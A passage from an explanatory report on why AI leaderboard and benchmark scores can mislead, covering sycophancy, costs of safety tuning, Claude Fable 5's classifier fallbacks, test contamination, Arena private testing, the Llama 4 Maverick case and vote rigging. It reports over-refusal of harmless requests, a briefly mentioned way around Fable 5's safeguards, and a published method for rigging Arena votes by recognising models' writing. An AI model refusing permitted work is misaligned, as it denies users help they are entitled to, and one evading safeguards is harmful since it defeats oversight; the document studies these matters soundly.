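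### When users wanted GPT-4o back

Four months later, users objected to the opposite change. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it then made GPT-5 warmer. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

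GPT-5 did well in blind votes, and its chat version led Scale AI's ranking that corrects for style. Those voters compared single replies, while the people who wanted GPT-4o back had often talked to it for months. Someone can prefer GPT-5's answer to a question and still miss talking to GPT-4o.

The protest shows that a model that scores better on the usual measures can be a worse product for people who valued something those measures leave out. It doesn't show that most users preferred GPT-4o, and some may have objected to losing a familiar tool without warning, regardless of its tone.

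### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Warmth is valuable to users. A person who is grieving or frightened may want comfort as much as information, and someone who finds a model disrespectful may stop using it. Bluntness doesn't always help. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. People with the objective version added more words than those with the soft sycophantic one, but their finished emails were no better. On an easy task like this, a more agreeable assistant apparently did them no harm.

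Some evidence also suggests that a model can be accurate without being cold. In the warmth experiment, training models to be colder left two of the three, Qwen and GPT-4o, about as accurate as before, so their ordinary politeness was probably not making them much less accurate. Cheng and colleagues' experiment included warm replies that did not take the user's side, which shows that a model can disagree in a friendly way, at least when researchers write the instructions for it.

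Claude 2's reward model favoured corrections that came with an explanation far more often than those that didn't. A model could therefore regain some approval by explaining where the user went wrong, without giving up the right answer.

It is harder to train a model to do this reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on replies that were meant to be warmer without changing the facts. They checked a sample of the replies, but the models still became less accurate. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but they tested neither approach.

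Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. They would subtract a penalty whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief, set just high enough to stop training from making such replies more common:

penalty = β × log(average of e^(r/β) over endorsing replies / average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies)

The penalty is zero if correcting replies already have the higher average. In theory this penalty is the smallest change that prevents the increase, so it should preserve most of what people like about the trained model. The researchers did not train a model with it. It also requires a program that can detect endorsement, and a reply can endorse a false belief without stating it, for example by sympathising with the user and not correcting the mistake.

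## What safety tuning costs the user

Users also get a worse answer when a model declines to help, or helps less than it could, because a request looks dangerous. To limit help with such requests, developers can train the model to refuse them or run a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and replies and blocks any it flags. They can also send a flagged request to a weaker model, which answers in place of the one the user chose.

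These methods affect rankings differently. Training can change the model's behaviour on any prompt, including prompts unrelated to safety. A classifier doesn't change the model, and the company can make the classifier stricter or looser at any time. A handover to another model produces an ordinary answer, so a test score or vote for the first model may reflect the second model's work.

### Refusing harmless requests

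Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) test for over-refusal with prompts that sound sensitive but are safe to answer. OR-Bench also has a hard set of prompts closest to the boundary between safe and harmful requests. A model could get a perfect score on such tests by answering everything, so the results mean little without a second test of requests it should refuse.

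In a preference vote, a refusal usually competes with an answer. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one refuses 5% of prompts and loses every vote on those prompts. It wins 47.5% of votes overall, which puts it 17 Arena points behind the other model. That is about two thirds of the gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard in November. A model that refuses 1% of prompts would lose three or four points. The real penalty is probably smaller, because some voters will prefer a refusal when the other model has helped with something plainly harmful. In a small study by Schaeffer and colleagues, some safety evaluations correlated negatively with human judgements.

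A model can also give only the safe part of an answer. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI began training models to help as much as they can while leaving out dangerous detail, instead of either helping fully or refusing. A question about cleaning products might get a warning about which ones not to mix and why, without a recipe for toxic gas. Refusal tests count such a reply as an answer, even if the user needed what the model left out.

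### What safety training does to the answers

Safety training can also weaken unrelated skills. In 2025, Huang and colleagues called the resulting loss of reasoning ability a "safety tax". Kim and colleagues measured a loss of about five benchmark points in a small model after harmlessness training.

Ordinary benchmark questions rarely set off a model's safety training, so they can reveal only its side effects. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) instead used harmless prompts that sound risky, taken from XSTest and OR-Bench, to compare four open-weight models with altered copies of themselves. They made each copy by removing a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, from the model's weights. This removes most refusals and leaves most other abilities intact.

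Both versions answered 300 prompts in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini chose the more useful reply. The researchers defined the cost of safety training in a language as

cost = P(judge prefers the reply from the version without safety training)

On the hard OR-Bench prompts, differences in refusals largely explained why safety tuning reduced helpfulness more in some languages than in others, but they explained much less on the other prompts. Even when both versions of the model complied, the judge often found that the safety-trained one gave fewer practical steps, covered less or was less accurate. A user could not tell that a fuller answer had been possible.

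According to the paper, people who write in other languages generally lose more to safety tuning than English speakers do. Chinese speakers, for example, got nearly the same protection from harmful replies as English speakers but lost more in most of the models. The pattern is clear in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The differences were smaller in Llama 3.3, and in Qwen3 English speakers lost the most.

Yoon and colleagues also checked their method by training two versions of a small Qwen3 model from the same starting point. Both were trained on 60,000 multilingual examples, then one was given 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The table shows the loss from safety tuning in this experiment and in the released Qwen3-32B, measured with the altered copy.

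| Language | Small model trained for the study | Released Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

Both methods show that English users lose the most from safety tuning in this model family, which supports the use of altered copies. But this also means that the only experiment that trained models with and without safety data contradicts the paper's general conclusion about which users lose more. The researchers attribute Qwen3 users' small losses outside English to safety training that often fails to take effect in other languages, which also leaves those users less protected. This is hardly surprising in the small model, since all of its safety examples were in English.

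The judge's choices seem reasonable. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese reviewed about 100 pairs per language and, excluding pairs that either the speaker or the judge called a tie, agreed with the judge 88–93% of the time. The drawbacks apply only to prompts chosen to sound risky, so a person who mostly asks for recipes or spreadsheet formulas would seldom encounter them. The study firmly establishes that the size of the drawbacks varies with language, but which language is most affected depends on the model.

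### Claude Fable 5 and the model that stood in for it

Outside researchers can't make an altered copy of a closed model, but Anthropic sells one of its models in two forms. On 9 June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small group of approved organisations. On Fable 5, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they flagged one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

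Anthropic said it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Evaluators met it more often:

| Where | How often the safeguards stepped in |
|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | under 5% |
| Tasks in the Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
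| Attempts at Terminal-Bench jobs | 20.9% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The index and exam figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which found that science questions set off most of the fallbacks. The website Digital Applied (2026) took the Terminal-Bench figure from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's because benchmarks contain far more specialist questions than everyday use does.

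The published scores therefore belong to a combination of two models. If *f* is the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 handled,

published score = (1 − f) × Fable's score on its own tasks + f × Opus's score on the flagged tasks

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, Fable 5 scored 53% with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%. If Opus did as well on the flagged questions as on the whole exam, it supplied about four of the 53 points, and Fable 5 scored about 54% on the questions it answered itself. Counting the flagged questions as failures would then have lowered the result to 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

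Refusals can greatly lower a model's benchmark score when they count as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

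The lower GPQA score applies to developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API without setting up a fallback, because the API returned a refusal by default. Someone who typed the same question into Anthropic's app would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, probably a correct one. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself knows biology.

Evaluators could also miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs with checkable results, separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those where Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, against 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, but those tasks may have been harder, so the handover may not account for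 the whole drop.

How often a user's sessions fall back depends on their subject, which an average across all sessions doesn't show. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or security, and all of those fall back while no others do. The average fallback rate is only 4%, but biologists and security engineers never get an answer about their field from the model they are paying for. A programmer building an online shop gets the full model nearly all the time.

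Voters would probably notice a handover to Opus much less than a refusal. Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8, scores level with the newest Fable on Arena's text board, so an Opus reply under Fable's name should lose Fable few votes in everyday chat. The difference between the models matters more in a long technical job, where the weaker model may fail to finish work the stronger one began.

### The safeguards keep changing

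Anthropic originally applied one of Fable 5's restrictions without telling users. The model's system card said the company would identify requests aimed at developing leading language models and make the replies less effective. The software developer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and began visibly redirecting these requests to Opus 4.8. Hidden restrictions are especially bad for evaluation because a tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the company has limited it.

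A way around Fable 5's safeguards then led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model for a time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

In August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research. A nurse who tried Fable 5 in June and again in late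 August would have had quite different experiences, even though its name on the leaderboard was the same.

A harmless request can still set off a safety classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the checks on Claude Opus 5. A small program reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the text. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. A programmer who asks for a routine change to a project could trigger a fallback because of a security file elsewhere in it. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5, though.

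Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Opus 5. The AI tools company Vellum compared Anthropic's published scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos 5.1 got 60.9% and Fable 5.1 got 55.8%. The two are the same model, and Vellum attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted some jobs. The gap is close to a direct measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance, although five points on a 66-job test is only three or four jobs, and chance could account for some of that.

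Fable 5.2, launched in November, still has the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and that customers using the programming interface must set up the fallback themselves. It gives no fallback rate for the new model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score very little there. This doesn't prove that the safeguards have become less intrusive since Fable 5.1, because the two comparisons used different tests. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

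### Scores for a version the public can't use

Some launch results are measured without the model's safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on two benchmarks that require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The released version helps with code review and patching but refuses to write such attacks, even to demonstrate that a flaw is real, so a customer who tried the same tasks would score far lower. OpenAI said it planned to give defenders less restricted access in the following weeks.

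In its comparisons with Claude in the same announcement, OpenAI handles safeguards in several ways. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. On a health test, it used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5.1 refused. The scores listed for Fable on ExploitGym and on a test of reading computer screens are Mythos's. OpenAI discloses all this in footnotes, but a reader who looks only at the columns would assume each describes a single product.

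Most of the Claude scores in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 are with the safeguards on, but the cybersecurity and protein design results are from Mythos 5.2, without those safeguards. Scores without safeguards help governments and security teams judge what the model could do for someone who got past the protections or stole it, but they are a poor guide for a customer choosing a subscription.

### What the safeguards prevent

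Most people who benefit from safeguards never see them work, and neither benchmarks nor preference votes reward a model for preventing an attack. But the risk of misuse is real. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation. Anthropic's assessments also found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere.

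The classifiers reduced this risk considerably. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks when nobody tried to evade them. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing attack code and avoiding detection, even when the partner used 30 publicly known tricks. In more than 1,000 hours of paid attempts, outsiders found no method that worked on every kind of request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The withdrawal in June showed that the safeguards were still not secure.

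Users also got the model sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. For a programmer, getting the model earlier outweighs an occasional needless fallback, but a virologist gained much less from the early release.

Monitoring conversations after the model replies can catch misuse without interrupting users. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after answering. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

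Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a problem if every flag blocked an answer. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 conversations the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. About 13 innocent users would lose an answer for every harmful conversation stopped. If a flag only sends the conversation for review, those users still get their answers. But review comes too late when a single reply contains the dangerous information, so Anthropic still blocks some requests in advance.

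## How a leaderboard position can rise without a better product

A high ranking is good publicity, so companies have a reason to prepare their models for the tests that determine it. Some of that preparation makes a model better at the work the tests are meant to measure, but some only raises its score. Leaked test questions or lucky votes can also raise a model's score without anyone trying to cheat.

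### Questions the model has already seen

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability if the model learned some of the answers in training. This can happen by accident, because companies train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people copy and discuss benchmark questions. If a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model remembers all of those answers, then

score = (1 − c) × accuracy on new questions + c × 100%

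If a tenth of the test has leaked and models answer all the leaked questions correctly, a model that would get 60% of new questions right scores 64%, and one that would get 95% right scores 95.5%. A leak therefore helps weak models more than strong ones and makes the gap between them look smaller.

Leaks can affect Arena too, because some prompts recur from month to month, although its users' steady supply of new ones should reduce the problem. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to models from the AI company Cohere. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-identical wording. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, so it sees some of the next month's prompts in advance.

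Arena's users repeatedly ask how many r's there are in "strawberry". A model can learn the answer without getting better at counting letters in other words. A repeated prompt distorts scores less than leaked test answers do, because the developer still has to work out which reply voters will like. Arena also filters out many repeats before it calculates scores. This filter, which Arena strengthened in July 2025, discards around 10% of votes.

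### Training on look-alike tasks

Training a model on tasks that resemble a test can raise its score even if none of the questions leak. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena conversations. The rest covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

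The copies then answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, the automatic test made from difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o compared their replies with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The copies also took MMLU, the multiple-choice test of broad knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

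The win rate rose by 112%, equivalent to about 200 Arena points against a fixed opponent. The MMLU score fell slightly.

Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes, so it doesn't show that a model would gain this much on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that hadn't been trained for the experiment, and it could be lower for models trained on Arena conversations.

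The experiment also doesn't settle whether the training made the model worse for anyone. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the general skill. But MMLU consists of exam questions, and a model that got better at answering people's requests might not improve on those. A better check would use requests from people who have never visited Arena. If the model improved as much on those requests, the Arena data would have made it a better product.

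### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose two equally good models are tested on 12 benchmarks, and chance decides which one scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about six. If a company publishes only the benchmarks where its model leads, that model will appear to be better on every test.

A company can also choose which version of its model to run on each test. Meta released the Llama 4 family of models in April 2025. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results had been "fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

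LeCun did not say how much this raised the scores, but another Llama 4 result shows how much one scoring rule can affect a score. Artificial Analysis at first gave the models no credit on some multiple-choice questions when they wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Llama 4 Scout's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 36 to 43 when Artificial Analysis began accepting that wording. The score of the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50.

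The correction was reasonable, since the answers were right. But a company that tests its own model against a rival's sets the scoring rules itself, and it is more likely to notice a rule that lowers its own model's score by seven points than one that lowers the rival's by the same amount.

### Secret test questions

An independent tester can remove much of this choice by giving every model the same tests under the same rules. It can also keep the questions secret to prevent leaks. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of secret test data in its Intelligence Index to 40% to make the index harder to game. The secret data included all of AA-Briefcase, the test built from long office projects, and the solutions to another test, CritPt. The company planned to raise the share again in version 5.

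Keeping more of the index secret reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If leaks add five points to a model's average on the public tests, they raise its index score by four points when 20% of the index is secret and by three when 40% is. An Anthropic model led the index both before and after the change. This is only weak evidence that its lead didn't come from leaked questions, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests at the same time.

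Secrecy also has limits. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so the test stays secret only if the developer doesn't keep the questions for training. Even then, developers can train on similar tasks. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes, such as the answer-key errors that Artificial Analysis corrected in another of its tests in the September update.

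### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about who can test models on Arena before release and what they have to publish. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models to voters less often than rival models.

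Arena let developers enter unreleased variants of a model under code names. These variants usually share a base model and differ in their post-training. Developers saw each variant's score privately, could release the one they liked best, and did not have to publish the other scores.

The researchers found these variants by asking anonymous models on the site who had made them. They counted 27 from Meta in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from universities. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so the counts are approximate.

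"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found large differences in how often Arena showed each company's models. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for the most-shown model from Reka, a small company. Over the whole period, OpenAI received about 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with public weights but non-public training data and code received 29.7% in total.

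More votes don't raise a model's expected score, because the Bradley–Terry calculation accounts for how often each model appears and which opponents it faces. They do make the score more precise, and they give the developer more prompts and replies to learn from. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies have more of these models. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of its battles. The paper's figures give a similar share, 38.6%, when its 8.9% for fully open-source models is included.

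Retiring models can change the rankings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated four models competing at two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. When one model left halfway through, its old results still counted towards the others' scores, and two of the remaining models ended up ranked too high. The effect on Arena is probably smaller, because the simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses. One beat another 90% of the time at the first kind of task and 20% of the time at the second.

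The researchers called private testing an undisclosed policy for a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

### How much of the best score is luck?

Publishing only the best of several scores introduces a bias even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company enters *N* equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. That corresponds to a margin of plus or minus 10, typical of a new model on Arena. The best variant will look better than it is by an average of

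e_N × standard error

where e_N is the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Equally good variants | e_N | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points |

Each additional variant tested adds less to the overstatement, and going from 10 to 50 adds only about three points. The number of votes has a larger effect, since quadrupling it halves the standard error and therefore the overstatement.

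Arena's own simulation produced nearly the same result, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also noted that the gain fades, because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release and the new ones have no connection with the lucky start. If the score combines old and new votes equally, then

remaining overstatement = initial overstatement × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

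If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, the error falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2.5 after 10,000. But companies advertise their scores at launch, when the error is largest. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board by seven points, which is less than an 11-point error.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains. One part of their paper gives roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives roughly 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more variants should never reduce the gain.

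*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, says the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. By the table's method, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires 65. Both are far more than the 5 points that chance contributes in the example.

Arena simulated identical variants, so its 11-point gain comes entirely from luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in strength, so most of their gain would come from choosing a model that voters prefer.

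### Two experiments on the real leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere image model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

Arena was therefore right that the difference was statistical noise, but a company could still have published the higher score and gained several places without improving the model, as Singh and colleagues argued.

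In a second experiment, they entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

When variants really differ, luck accounts for less of the winner's lead. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has a standard error of *s*, then on average

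winner's measured lead over the average variant = e_N × √(τ² + s²)

real share of that lead = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 15 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation (*s*) of 5. The best-scoring of 27 variants will score about 32 points above the average variant, and 90% of that lead, or 28 points, will be real. In this example, private testing mostly finds the model that voters like best.

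Arena argues that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing", The Decoder reported. That is true if voters prefer the most useful model, but they also reward length and agreement with the user. A company that picks the variant with the most votes may therefore get a wordier or more flattering one. The risk resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models.

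A model's rank by votes can differ greatly from its rank by usage. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was only 20th on Arena in April 2025. It ranked first by usage on OpenRouter that month, with 1.21 trillion tokens. But Willison pointed out that a single large customer could change OpenRouter's ranking, so this doesn't prove that most people would prefer Claude.

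### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a misleading Arena score is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement gave Maverick a score of 1417, which put it in second place. Willison's *Llama 4* recorded that the announcement attributed this score to an "experimental chat version". People couldn't download that version, because Meta released a different one under the name Maverick.

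Testers soon reported that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. In response, Arena published more than 2,000 of the chat version's battles, including the prompts, replies and votes. The replies were long and heavily formatted, and often included emoticons. With style control on, the chat version fell from second place to fifth.

Arena then tested the released version. The Decoder reported that it was in 32nd place by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

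Length and formatting explain only a small part of the 30-place difference, since correcting for them lowered the chat version by just three places. Its tone may have helped, or its replies may have been better in other ways. Rankings can also exaggerate differences, because many models in the middle of the leaderboard have nearly equal scores.

Meta hadn't broken an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena allowed customised models and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. But the leaderboard didn't show that the score belonged to a different model from the one readers could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle,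 separately denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

The released Maverick scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it did badly with long documents. On a test that asks about the events of long stories, it got 28.1% right with 120,000 tokens of text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Arena voters would never have noticed this, because the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

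Meta could have avoided the controversy by releasing the version that voters liked. Its users would then have received the model that earned the score, although nobody has shown that it would have been more useful to them.

### Could someone rig the votes?

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but a model's writing can reveal which one it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The researchers collected 50 replies from each of 22 models to the same prompts, then trained a simple program to recognise a given model from the words in its reply. With well-chosen prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time.

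An attacker could use such a program to vote for one model whenever it appears. In the researchers' simulation, moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes, and moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127. The target model didn't appear for many of the attacker's prompts, so the two attacks needed about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts in total, respectively.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. Arena calculates all scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target's score. Suppose the target has often beaten model A. If the attacker votes for A against model B, A's score rises, and the target's past wins over A count for more. The attacker can therefore use nearly every battle. In simulations starting from about 1.7 million real votes, a few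 hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

Both groups warned Arena in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of its data. Arena's developers helped with the first study, and at that time they knew of no real attempt to rig the rankings. Arena already had bot protection and limited how often one person could vote, and it was adding more checks. These measures would make an attack slower and more expensive, especially one that needs 45,000 prompts, but a patient attacker with many accounts would be harder to stop.

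### When two votes decide first place

A close ranking can depend on very few votes even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes must be removed to change the leader. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

In both votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such surprises have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry score, since each vote pulls the score by an amount proportional to

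result − predicted chance of winning

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A loss in an even contest has a pull of −0.5, and a loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning has a pull of −0.95. Even so, two surprising votes among thousands can reverse only scores that were already almost equal. The two GPT-4 models were in effect tied.

The researchers applied the same test to other rankings:

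| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| US professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result shows that rankings outside AI can be fragile too. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also ranked only six models, and a clear gap between the top two would make any ranking more stable.

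The test removes the most influential votes on purpose, so it doesn't show how often first place would change by chance. Careless voting is a more realistic problem. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena revised its rules within weeks of the publication of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The policy LMArena (2025) published in May kept a model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard, but not the full conversations.

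In July 2025 the leaderboard's operator began giving less weight to battles between models that meet often, so that frequently shown models no longer dominate the calculation. In September it added a filter for users with abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough votes had come in after release.

The rule most relevant to the Maverick affair is in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the model Arena tested is identical to the one it intends to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the new version.

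Developers can still test several variants and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Willison wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants a company had tried and their scores. Arena still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the developer, and its policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants.

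Arena could allow private testing but remove the luck from it by calculating a released model's score only from votes cast after its release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes cast from 1 July, when the model returned with stricter safeguards. Scores would be less precise at launch, when companies and customers follow them most closely.

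## Average success and dependable success

Even without leaked questions or lucky votes, a benchmark score measures only how often a model succeeds on average. Someone who gives a model the same kind of work every day also needs to know whether it will succeed again tomorrow. In a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This category covered invented facts, other mistakes and the work of checking for them.

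### At least once, or every time

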